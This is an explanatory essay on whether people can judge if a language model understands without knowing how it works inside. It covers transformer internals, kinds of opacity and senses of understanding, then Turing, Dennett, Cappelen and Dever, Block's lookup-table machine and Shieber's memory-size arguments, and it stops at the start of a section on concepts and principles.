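# Can we judge whether a language model understands if we do not know how it works inside?

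## What is hidden in a language model, and what is being asked

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to write software, summarise contracts and talk through a diagnosis, and many users casually say that the model understood the question. The engineers who train these models cannot fully explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Some people conclude that nobody can say whether a model understands anything. Others reply that nobody can fully explain how a human brain does it either, and that teachers, judges and friends still assess other people's understanding every day.

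Much depends on what exactly is unknown, and that takes some acquaintance with the machinery.

### From text to numbers and back

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A convenient example is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. More capable models now exist, but OpenAI published this one's dimensions in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

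The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This model has a fixed vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, and each has its own row of 2,880 numbers, called a vector, in a large table. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025), uses the example "The best pet is a". The program looks up the row for each token in this phrase, and from then on the model works only with those vectors.

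Each vector passes through 36 layers. Each layer computes a change from the vector and adds it, so the vector is a running total of the layers' contributions. Researchers call it the residual stream. Every layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which compares the current position in the text with earlier positions and copies information from those that score as relevant. This is how "pet" can affect what happens at "a". The second comes from a block of simple units, or neurons, which work on each position separately. Each neuron computes a single number from the running vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how the neuron then adds that number times one fixed vector to the residual stream. If x is the vector that reaches a layer, A the contribution of attention and M that of the neurons, the next layer receives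 x + A + M. After 36 layers, the vector is the row from the table plus 72 additions.

At the end, the model compares the last vector with a second table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula gives a token with score s the probability e^s divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. For example, "dog" might have probability 0.4 and "cat" 0.3. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

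A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. They make up the two tables and determine what attention matches and what each neuron responds to. The activations are the numbers the network computes for one input, such as the residual stream and the outputs of the neurons. Changing a comma in the question changes the activations but not the weights. The model has 116.8 billion weights, but only about 5.1 billion take part in processing any one token, because each layer sorts its neurons into 128 groups and uses four groups at a time.

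Newer designs are a little more complicated. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights by the count on Kimi's technical blog. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), it has 93 layers, and a layer can also use the residual streams of earlier layers and combine them in varying proportions, whereas an ordinary transformer layer has only the running total.

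No person chooses the weights. They start out random, and a training program feeds the model real text, has it predict each next token and computes a penalty. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "dog" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.61; at 0.8 it is about 0.22. The program uses calculus to find whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the penalty, then changes all the weights slightly at the same time. OpenAI repeated this over trillions of tokens, then trained the model further to reason through problems and use tools.

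The penalty depends on the prediction alone, so a tidy method earns nothing extra. The forum post *Understanding LLMs* traces the messiness of trained models to this. Beckmann and Queloz draw a more general moral, that the training objective reveals little about how a model meets it. Tallying which words tend to follow which would lower the penalty somewhat, and so would something far more elaborate. (Some philosophers and linguists hold that a system trained only to predict text could not understand anything whatever it had learned, which is a separate dispute.)

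### Every weight readable, the whole unexplained

Anyone can inspect the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which fit in a file of about 61 gigabytes. Two of its tables, for example, have 201,088 rows of 2,880 numbers each, for a total of 1.16 billion weights, which matches OpenAI's figure. Moonshot AI also released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, as Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. Anyone with enough hardware can record every activation such a model computes and repeat the arithmetic. In that sense, we can fully explain why the model wrote "dog" by saying that these billions of multiplications and additions gave "dog" a high score.

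As an explanation, this is nearly useless, for much the same reason that the ones and zeros of a compiled program are. Elhage and colleagues compared studying transformers to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, in a passage that testingthewaters (2026) quotes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. The comparison understates the difficulty, because a compiled program once had source code, with names and purposes that a programmer gave its parts, and a trained network never did. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells language models, makes this contrast in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that a character in a video game speaks a line because a person programmed it to, whereas language models are "grown more than they are built".

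Language models are hard to inspect partly because they are so large. Reading one weight of gpt-oss-120b per second, without sleeping, would take about 3,700 years, and reading Kimi K3 at the same rate would take nearly 89,000. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, argues that size alone is enough to defeat inspection. He takes a model simple enough to follow, adds one suspect property and checks whether the model becomes opaque. Small models can use continuous numbers or nonlinear functions and stay transparent, but making a model large enough does make it opaque. For example, a program might sort film reviews by adding up evidence from single words. If eight favourable words outweigh four unfavourable ones, a person can see why the review was classed as positive. If the result depends on a million small contributions, nobody can hold them all in mind, even though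 each is simple and independent of the rest.

Neurons' contributions in a transformer are not independent, because what a neuron adds in one layer matters only through what later layers do with it. It is also not settled how much a single neuron means. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons seem to respond to several kinds of thing. Cammarata's working hypothesis, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is that most neurons in large modern models have one main function that a person can recognise.

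### What "opaque" can mean

People who call a language model a black box may be making any of three complaints, and the argument about whether the model understands is different for each.

One complaint is that users lack access to the model's inner workings. A person who uses ChatGPT through a website sees only the text they type and the text they get back. This limit depends on the user's position. OpenAI's staff can observe what happens in between, and anyone who downloads an open model can do the same with that model.

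A different complaint is that we lack an explanation of how the models work, and developers lack one too. Sharkey and colleagues write that developers design the training process but, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Interpretability research tries to supply the missing explanation from a model's weights and activations. Anthropic (2025) describes its procedure as finding features, which are patterns of activation that stand for something recognisable, and then circuits, the processes by which features interact to produce an output. A full explanation is still far off. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team long aimed for one but now concentrates more on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

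The most serious complaint is that no explanation exists that a human could follow. Søgaard cites a definition that comes close to this from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a process epistemically opaque when a scientist cannot possibly know all the factors that bear on what the process justifies us in claiming. The web article *Is intelligence understandable in principle?* is more hopeful. It points out that before biochemistry, people could have doubted that humans would ever understand what makes flesh alive, yet there turned out to be plenty to understand. This precedent is a good reason to think that models work for reasons we can discover. It is a weaker reason to think that there will be few enough of them for one person to survey, and the million small contributions were too many for that.

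Lack of access and lack of explanation are easy to confuse. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, describes a university event in November 2026 at which the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience who fully understands how modern AIs work. The options included computer scientists, employees of the big laboratories and two famous pioneers. Shoshany answered that AIs are black boxes and that no one fully understands them. Henry, a self-described armchair researcher, agrees that no one does but objects to the term "black boxes", because people who hold the weights can look inside and just haven't finished making sense of what they see. From here on, "opacity" on its own means lack of explanation.

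### What "understanding" can mean

The word "understands" is also ambiguous. Suppose a pupil learns to divide fractions by turning the second one upside down and multiplying. She may understand this in the sense of competent use, meaning that she gets the right answers on new problems as well as on the ones in the book.

She may also have an inner grasp of how things are connected, so that she sees why the rule works, could rebuild it if she forgot it and would notice where it stops applying. Beckmann and Queloz take this grasp to be the core of understanding. They find wide agreement among philosophers, from Wittgenstein, who said that understanding consists in "seeing connections", to recent work in epistemology. On their account, this grasp lets someone cope with new circumstances and work out what would have happened if things had been different. It therefore tends to show up in competent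 use, though a pupil with a good enough memory could imitate it for a while.

The ability to explain is different from inner grasp. One pupil can grasp a rule but be very bad at telling a classmate why it works, and another can recite the textbook's explanation without following it. The last kind of understanding is felt comprehension, the experience of something falling into place. People can have that feeling when they are mistaken, and whether a machine has any experiences is a question about consciousness with its own literature. Like the dispute over language models, the rest of this report is mainly about competent use, inner grasp and the ability to explain.

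### The argument, and the objection from the brain

Put in steps, the sceptical argument runs:

1. Nobody knows how a language model's weights produce its outputs.
2. One can judge whether a system understands only by knowing how it produces its outputs.
3. So nobody can judge whether a language model understands.

Step 1 is about the lack of an explanation of how the model works. If it were only about lack of access to the model's internals, the conclusion would apply to users, but developers could still judge whether the model understands. If no explanation that a human could follow existed, the conclusion would be permanent. As things stand, research in the next decade could produce an explanation, and the conclusion would no longer hold.

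The conclusion follows only if "knowing how" means the same thing in both steps. If it means having a complete account, step 1 is true, but step 2 is very demanding, because we could not reach any verdict until we knew every detail. If it means knowing something relevant about the process, such as enough to rule out a lookup table (a stored list that pairs every possible input with an output and computes nothing), step 2 is much easier to accept. But step 1 then means that nobody knows even that much, which could already be false.

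Step 2 is also stronger for some senses of understanding than for others. A driving examiner can establish competent use without any theory of the candidate's nervous system. The step is more persuasive for inner grasp, because a grasp of connections and a large stock of memorised answers might look alike from outside for a long time.

The best-known objection applies the same argument to people. Nobody knows in full how a neighbour's brain produces her sentences. Sharkey and colleagues concede in a footnote that even if language models wrote by the same processes as people, explaining them would still be hard, because no mechanistic account of human writing exists. Henry likewise remarks that the quiz about AI has the same answer for brains. By step 2, then, nobody could judge whether another person understands anything. Hardly anyone believes that, so anyone who wants to keep the argument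 must either give up step 2 as it stands or find a relevant difference between the neighbour and the machine. Philosophers have long discussed the human case as the problem of other minds, the question of how anyone can know that other people have minds when only their behaviour can be observed.

The objection targets step 2 and leaves open whether any model understands. If the argument is sound, it rules out confident denial as firmly as confident attribution, which some people who use it overlook. Someone who says that nobody knows how these systems work, but that they obviously understand nothing, is applying the argument only to the claim that they understand. Steps 1 to 3 support suspending judgement, so denying that a model understands needs separate grounds.

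There are several possible replies to this argument. One can reject step 2 and hold that sufficiently varied and novel behaviour is enough to judge whether a system understands. One can accept step 2, because the same behaviour can come from a process that understands or from one that does not, and wait until the process is known. Some critics reject step 2 for a different reason. They hold that a model trained on text lacks whatever connects words to the things they are about, so one can deny that it understands without looking inside. Others exempt people from step 2 because other human beings resemble us in body and upbringing and a machine does not. Interpretability researchers can dispute step 1 if what they have already found is enough for a partial verdict. One can also question the comparison and argue that brains and language models are opaque in different ways or to different degrees.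 Finally, a thorough sceptic can accept the whole argument, including what it implies about the neighbour.

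## The view that behaviour is enough

Those who reject step 2 of the sceptical argument, that we can't judge understanding without knowing the inner process, can reply that people have always judged it by behaviour, in animals as well as in one another. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) recounts how researchers first looked for cognition outside our species in primates, birds and dolphins, then in bees and octopuses, and recently in bacteria, plants and slime moulds, which have no neurons. Many biologists doubt the claims about plants, but researchers could study octopuses without a complete account of the octopus's nervous system.

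Some who hold this view mean that behaviour is good evidence of understanding, as a rash is good evidence of measles. Others make the stronger claim that understanding is nothing more than behaving, or being ready to behave, in the right ways. Either claim is enough to reject step 2, but the stronger one is easier to refute.

### The oral examination

The mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator types questions to a man and a machine in another room, so that looks and voice play no part, and has to work out which is which. Turing granted that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose, so he attached little weight to failure. He also wanted to allow for a machine whose builders could not satisfactorily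 describe how it worked because they had arrived at it largely by experiment, a description that fairly fits a trained neural network.

Turing answered an objection from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, the only way to know that another man thinks is to be that man. Each of us would then believe that we think and others do not. Instead of arguing about this for ever, he said, we keep to a "polite convention that everyone thinks".

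The convention is a weak argument, because politeness is not evidence and we could extend it to our neighbours without extending it to machines. Turing then makes a better point, that examiners already play his game, without the second contestant, when they use an oral examination to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagines a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's genial Mr Pickwick would hardly mind being compared to that. The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one.

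A candidate could have memorised any one of these answers, but each question depends on the answer before it, so memorising them all would require having replies ready for questions the examiner had not yet thought of. Turing contrasts this with a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet, which would fail at the first question. The examination is a test of inner understanding through competent performance, and a much weaker test of the feelings that Jefferson also asked for. Turing admitted that there was a mystery about consciousness but denied that anyone had to solve it first, which is reasonable if the question is about understanding.

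### Predicting a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict the next move of a chess-playing computer. A person could trace the electricity through the circuits, which he calls the physical stance, or follow the program's instructions, which he calls the design stance. The third way, the intentional stance, is to treat the machine as if it had beliefs and desires, and work out the best move for a player who wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board. Someone taking this stance expects the computer to move its queen if a pawn attacks it, whatever the circuits are made of.

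The best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, and tracing the circuits was hopeless in practice. People could still predict a program's moves by treating it as a rational opponent. Dennett points out that we do the same with animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without having studied its brain.

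At this stage he claimed only that ascribing beliefs to the computer lets us predict what it does, so he called doubts about whether it really has beliefs "misplaced". His later paper *Real Patterns* (1991) goes further and argues that such predictions succeed because they pick up on something real.

Dennett defines "really there" with a test from the mathematics of randomness. A picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If each row is ten black dots, ten white, ten black and so on, one can instead send that rule and a list of any dots that break it. With ten stray dots, the list takes about 100 bits, since ten bits are enough to pick out one dot in 900, and the rule takes a few dozen more. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.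 In pure noise, listing the exceptions takes at least as many bits as the rule saves.

He then applies the test to the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. This rule governs everything that happens in the grid, and nothing is hidden. Yet in principle one could arrange trillions of cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer who knows only the rule could predict every cell perfectly by computing a few hundred thousand ticks, and never notice the chess. Another observer who sees that it is chess can work out the likely next move in her head with far less work, though she will sometimes be wrong.

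The first observer is much like someone who has all the weights of a language model and can repeat its arithmetic. That observer can know everything about the parts without seeing the chess, which a player can recognise while knowing almost nothing about the parts. Dennett thinks beliefs are likewise real patterns in what a person does and would do, and that they need not correspond to separate items in the head, any more than a bird's wing has to contain the principles of aerodynamics.

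### Starting from what models do

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They start from the ordinary observation that if we ask it for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells us. They then add a series of plausible links. Whatever understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and believes what it knows. Answering is an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals. Cappelen and Dever offer each link as good evidence, not as a necessary truth, and they leave consciousness out of the argument.

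Most sceptics will object that the opening observation seems to assume what is in dispute. Cappelen and Dever defend it partly as sound method. A biologist who wants to study frogs starts by finding some, without first settling on a theory of what makes something a frog. To learn whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we have Mandarin speakers talk to her, although no linguist can state all the rules of Mandarin. Cappelen and Dever think starting from the computation would be no better than starting from a theory, because getting from facts about arithmetic to conclusions about understanding is much harder than getting from one mental description to another. Economists, for example, explain purchases by what buyers want and believe, without mentioning neurons. "Humans, like LLMs, are opaque black boxes", they write, and we still find out easily enough that humans have mental lives.

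Cappelen and Dever also appeal to our track record of telling things that have minds from things that don't. If pressed, they would put our success rate at well over 99%. Hardly anyone thinks a pavement has a mind, for example. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that produced canned replies by simple rules, is an awkward case because it fooled some people. Cappelen and Dever answer that it did so only briefly. A company vice-president who didn't know he was typing to ELIZA wrote "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences. People have now talked to language models for far longer, and still say that the models answer their questions.

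This record is less reassuring than it looks, because until recently almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a person, so people have had little practice in judging whether something that talks has a mind. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge this difficulty and reply that readers of fiction readily attribute minds to creatures that look nothing like us. But a novelist tells her readers that the creature thinks, so they don't have to detect it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophy contains human-centred assumptions, but also accepts that such assumptions affect people's judgements about chatbots. If so, the agreement of millions of users is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may all be making the same mistake.

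Cappelen and Dever call the familiar reply that a language model is just autocomplete the "Just an X" fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, and it is also worth a hundred dollars. Turing had noticed the same habit in his critics, who were never impressed to hear how a machine might do something because they found any mechanical method "really rather base". Cappelen and Dever imagine a mathematician who makes a few marks on the blackboard, watches his colleagues' faces and continues in whatever direction makes their eyes light up. They say that if he is sensitive enough to prove lemmas this way and then build theorems on them, he is a mathematician with an odd method. Some readers will feel that the colleagues are doing the mathematics, and those readers are considering the process as well as the result.

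They are sceptical about interpretability too. Suppose researchers find a neuron in an image classifier that responds most strongly to a picture that looks to us like a dog's snout. The label "snout" is ours, and something further would have to make the neuron stand for snouts in the network. Failing to find something inside a network would not prove much either. A speaker might form her sentences using quick shortcuts that she once trained by checking them against the full rules of grammar. Someone who examined her brain while she talked would find only the shortcuts, but on their view she would still be following the rules.

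The first example is a good reason to be careful with labels. The second shows that a search can miss something, but that is no reason to ignore what it does find. Cappelen and Dever reject the demand that we know the mechanism before we judge, but they accept that facts about the mechanism can sometimes defeat a claim about the mind. For example, they deny that ELIZA understood anything because its rules were so narrow and inflexible.

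### Thermostats

A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is colder than its setting. We can predict this by assuming it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes it is at 18. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object is an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming it will behave rationally. If that is enough to have beliefs, a thermostat has them, and it is unremarkable for a language model to have them too.

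*Intentional Systems* (1971) already gives part of an answer. Dennett recommends the intentional stance when predicting from the design or the physics seems impractical. A thermostat's design can be described in one sentence, so talking about what it wants makes prediction no easier. The mental description also doesn't meet the standard of *Real Patterns*, because it is no shorter than the mechanical one.

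*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes turning this into a rule, under which mental terms are legitimate only when they unify episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat does not meet this condition, because every time it acts, a reading has crossed a threshold. A woman who learns that a colleague is allergic to nuts may check the label on a packet of biscuits and, a week later, telephone a restaurant. Her movements on the two occasions have nothing in common, but her knowledge of the allergy connects them. Similarly, if a user mentions the allergy to a language model, it may leave the almonds out of a recipe and later advise against a dish when the user asks about it in French. The two replies share few words, but the allergy explains both.

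This rule excludes the thermostat but does not sharply separate systems that understand from those that don't. The chess computer falls somewhere in between, and Dennett himself called its rationality "pinched and artificial". Such borderline cases are a problem only for someone who thinks a system must understand completely or not at all, but people can understand something partly, as many pupils do with fractions.

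### Useful but false

Navigators can find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth, although there is no such sphere. Perhaps talk about what a chatbot understands is also useful, even if it is not literally true.

Dennett replies that such success needs an explanation. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart matches the coast. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. So if people keep winning bets about a system by supposing that it has certain beliefs, the supposition must correspond to something. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks talk of beliefs is empty, but it does not show that such talk is literally true. People can also win bets by using the turning sphere, which corresponds to something real, the rotation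 of the earth, but misdescribes it.

Dennett calls his position a mild realism and accepts a surprising consequence of it. Two observers might each have a compact and reliable account of what a woman called Ella believes and intends, yet disagree about her on a matter of life and death. When one of them turns out to be right, the other can attribute the error to noise, as both have done before. Dennett holds that if their records are equally good over the long run, no deeper fact settles which account gives her real beliefs. Similarly, whether a language model understood may sometimes have no answer beyond which description works better for our purposes. Many people will find this hard to accept about Ella, and they are likely to want more than successful prediction for the model too.

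Cappelen and Dever argue that people mean it literally when they say that a chatbot understands. Someone who says that her refrigerator is angry will take it back when asked and explain that the ice machine is broken, but someone who says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will repeat the claim and add details. This is decent evidence that people mean what they say about chatbots, but they can be sincere and still all be mistaken. Cappelen and Dever respond to that possibility mostly by citing how reliably people detect minds, but that record comes from a world in which almost everything that talked was a person.

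### Two systems that behave alike

The most direct way to refute the view would be to find two systems that behave alike, only one of which understands. They would have to match on every question anyone might ask, including questions nobody has thought of. A poet reciting a sonnet and a recording of it don't qualify, because they behave alike only until someone asks a question. The usual candidate for the system without understanding is a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which finds all its replies in a lookup table.

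Even an imaginary pair of systems that behave identically, only one of which understands, would refute the claim that understanding is nothing more than behaviour. Anyone who makes that claim has to say that both systems understand or that neither does. Dennett leans in this direction. He thinks it can be rational to describe two patterns in the same way even when there is good evidence that different processes produced them.

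Behaviour can be good evidence of understanding even if we can imagine an impostor that behaves just like a person but does not understand. Cappelen and Dever argue that if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, the bare possibility that he is innocent does not make us less confident that he did it. A critic has to name something that people have and the imagined impostor lacks, show that understanding requires it, and show that language models lack it too.

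They are right that a bare possibility proves little, but it matters how likely the impostor is. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a system understands, once we have seen its behaviour, are the odds we gave before multiplied by

P(behaviour, if it understands) / P(behaviour, if it does not).

Suppose we start at even odds that a system understands. If good answers are a hundred times likelier from a system that understands than from one that does not, seeing them raises the odds to 100 to 1. If they are only twice as likely, the odds rise to 2 to 1. Developers train language models to reproduce text written by people who mostly understood what they were writing, so a model might produce good answers without understanding them, which would make those answers weaker evidence of understanding. Philosophers and researchers disagree about how far this applies. *The Philosophy of Language Models*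 (2026), a survey by Millière and Buckner, reports that some attribute the models' performance to human-like capacities and others to shallow pattern matching. To defeat the claim that good answers are evidence of understanding, a critic would have to show that training on text can easily produce a system that gives good answers without understanding, not merely that we can imagine one.

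## The view that the inner process decides

Ned Block's machine is the best-known reason for thinking that understanding takes more than sensible behaviour, however varied. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block defends what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He uses "intelligent" to mean able to think or reason at all, rather than clever, so his argument applies equally to understanding in the sense of inner grasp.

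### A machine that stores every conversation

Block first fixes two weaknesses in the view he means to attack. Turing's test relies on a judge, and judges make mistakes. ELIZA, a chatbot with canned replies, so impressed its inventor's secretary that she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block therefore drops the judge and supposes that we have some independent way to tell which replies are sensible. He also allows for people who are paralysed or playing dumb, who have the capacity to reply sensibly but can't or won't use it. The revised view is that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. This is hard to refute because, although an actor can pretend to be in pain, it is difficult to see how anyone could pretend to converse intelligently on every topic without being intelligent.

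Block then describes a machine that could. The number of exchanges that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people can only type so fast. A large team of programmers, with plenty of time and money, goes through these exchanges and records on tape those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To make the replies convincing, the team imagines how one particular person would answer, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.

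The machine only looks up its replies. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine searches the tape for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types out its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up. For a longer test, the team would prepare longer conversations.

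The machine gives a sensible answer to whatever the interrogator asks, so it is intelligent by the definition, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation and deserves the credit. The machine passes on the programmers' intelligence much as a two-way radio passes on a speaker's, except that the programmers did their thinking before anyone asked a question.

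Block says the machine would be just as unintelligent if the same tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because all it does is match and copy. Its failure is therefore not just a matter of its answers being second-hand. He allows that intelligent beings may work differently from us. If Martians made films we enjoyed and wrote for our journals, he says, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because the mechanisms in their heads were unfamiliar. His argument excludes only one way of producing sensible replies.

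Someone who thinks understanding is only behaviour can still insist that the machine understands, and that it seems stupid only because we picture an ordinary tape recorder. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it must credit understanding to a process that treats a question about grief exactly as it treats one about long division. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Shieber (2006) reports that most philosophers had come to agree with Block that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. Shieber, a computer scientist, agrees, but thinks the point matters much less in practice than philosophers suppose.

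### Why no real model is such a machine

Block considers the objection that his machine would be too big. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences to choose from each time, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. That is a good reply for his purpose. But no actual system could work this way, and that matters a great deal when we want to know whether an actual system understands.

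A language model is too small to be a lookup table with a separate entry for every prompt, and we can tell this from the number of weights without knowing what any of them does. If ten different tokens would be sensible at each position in a 20-token prompt, there are 10^20 possible prompts. Even if each entry were only a yes or no, which takes one bit, the table would need 10^20 bits. A model with a trillion (10^12) weights, each stored in 16 bits, holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so the table would be about six million times as large. The gap is even larger in practice, because most answers take far more than one bit and many prompts run to thousands of tokens. Each extra token makes the table ten times larger, while the model stays the same size.

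The calculation assumes that the model would answer most of the 10^20 prompts sensibly. People can try only a tiny fraction of them, and the model could easily store a table of just those prompts. Shieber addresses this problem with random sampling. Suppose a machine can answer at most half of all possible prompts sensibly, and testers draw k prompts at random. The probability that it answers more than three-quarters of the k prompts sensibly is at most e^(−k/16), which is less than one in 10^27 for 1,000 prompts. A machine that does this well can almost certainly answer more than half of all possible prompts sensibly, and half of 10^20 is still far too many to store.

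The weak point is the assumption that the prompts are random. Users tend to ask similar things, so a million popular questions may be a worse sample than a thousand that testers deliberately made strange.

Shieber also shows that we can rule out a memorising machine without knowing how big it is. A table that covers every conversation of n bits needs at least 2^n entries. He estimates that the whole universe can hold about 10^120 bits and rounds this up to 10^200, or roughly 2^665. A memorising machine the size of the universe would run out of replies after about 665 bits of conversation. English carries around five bits a word, so that is fewer than 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber 2014) also accounts for the time signals need to reach distant storage, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine a mile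 in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds. Even if a company discloses nothing about its model, a few minutes of varied conversation are enough to show that it is not a lookup table.

Step 1 of the sceptical argument is that nobody knows how a model's weights produce its outputs. If this means that we know nothing relevant about the process, it is false, because we know at least that the model uses each thing it stores to produce many answers.

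### Shallow rules

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) describes an argument made by critics of John Searle, another philosopher who denies that the right answers are enough for understanding. They argue that if a compact program can hold a conversation, the explanation for how it manages with so little storage will be that it has representations of abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Shieber likewise proposes that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson, who works on the theory of computation, finds such a criterion flattering to his field but is reluctant to endorse it. It would mean that two programs could always give the same replies and yet only one have a mind, because of how much memory each needed.

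A system can also get many answers out of one stored item without understanding anything. ELIZA searches for keywords and ranks "father" above "everybody", so if someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. The same question suits endless other sentences about fathers. In the example above, a rule that depends on a single token at a single position covers 10^19 of the 10^20 prompts. A trillion weights could hold a vast number of such rules, so the size argument does not exclude a large collection of them.

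ELIZA's rules give poor answers, but millions of better rules might give good answers most of the time. Block suggested something similar, a hybrid machine with a relatively small number of stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. The machine would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. Beckmann and Queloz cite research suggesting that language models memorise some passages word for word and exploit shallow correlations, though they think the models also do much more. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn that a model's success at a task does not show how it succeeded, because many methods could give the same results. They add that the pattern of its failures and its behaviour in odd cases can help to distinguish those methods.

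Block has another objection to making compactness the test. He imagines a robot whose computer contains a complete theory of your psychology. When asked for its favourite philosopher, the robot works out that you would say "Heraclitus" and gives that answer. It needs no more machinery to do this for ten years than for an hour. Block suspects that the robot simulates your thinking without doing any thinking itself, but he admits he hasn't fully argued the point. The example is much less persuasive than the tape, because many people would say that a system that goes through every step of your reasoning is reasoning.

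He also points out that anyone who adds a condition about storage has conceded his main claim, because how much a system stores is a fact about its inside. But Shieber's calculation shows that we can sometimes establish such facts from behaviour alone.

### What makes it true, and what gives us reason to believe it

A ring is gold because its atoms have 79 protons each. The goldsmiths of ancient Athens did not know about protons, but they could tell gold from brass by its weight, its softness and whether it tarnished. Someone can therefore have reason to believe that a ring is gold without knowing what makes it gold. Block relies on a similar idea from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that something may look like a typical example of a natural kind and turn out not to belong to it.

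Block's argument is about what makes it true that a system understands. If he is right, two systems can behave identically and differ in understanding because of what happens inside them. Step 2 of the sceptical argument is about how we can tell whether a system understands, and it says that we can do so only by knowing how the system produces its outputs. This does not follow from Block's conclusion, and Block does not infer it. People could recognise gold before physicists discovered the proton, even though the number of protons in its atoms is what makes it gold. Block accepts that we normally find out whether a system is intelligent by looking at what it can do, but adds that this is sometimes misleading.

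In Block's example, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He plays black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game. (The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that this really happened.) Anyone watching Jones would have good reason to think him a genius until they learned his method. So a discovery about the process can overturn a judgement based on behaviour. But the judgement was reasonable before the discovery, and spectators at other tournaments can reasonably judge players without knowing how they think.

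Nobody could build Block's machine, so it hardly affects the odds that good answers come from a system without understanding. A large collection of shallow rules could affect those odds a lot, because training might well produce one. To defend step 2 for language models, it would therefore be better to argue that shallow rules are likely and that questioning a model rarely exposes them. This position is reasonable but weaker than step 2. It requires enough knowledge of the process to make shallow rules improbable, which is far less than a full explanation, and better tests of behaviour might supply some of that knowledge.

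### Concepts, facts and principles

Block wishes he could say more about what the right kind of process would be. He says his machine lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires, and he thinks this richness may have something to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving. Several philosophers have since proposed more specific things to look for in a language model, and some think experiments have already found them.

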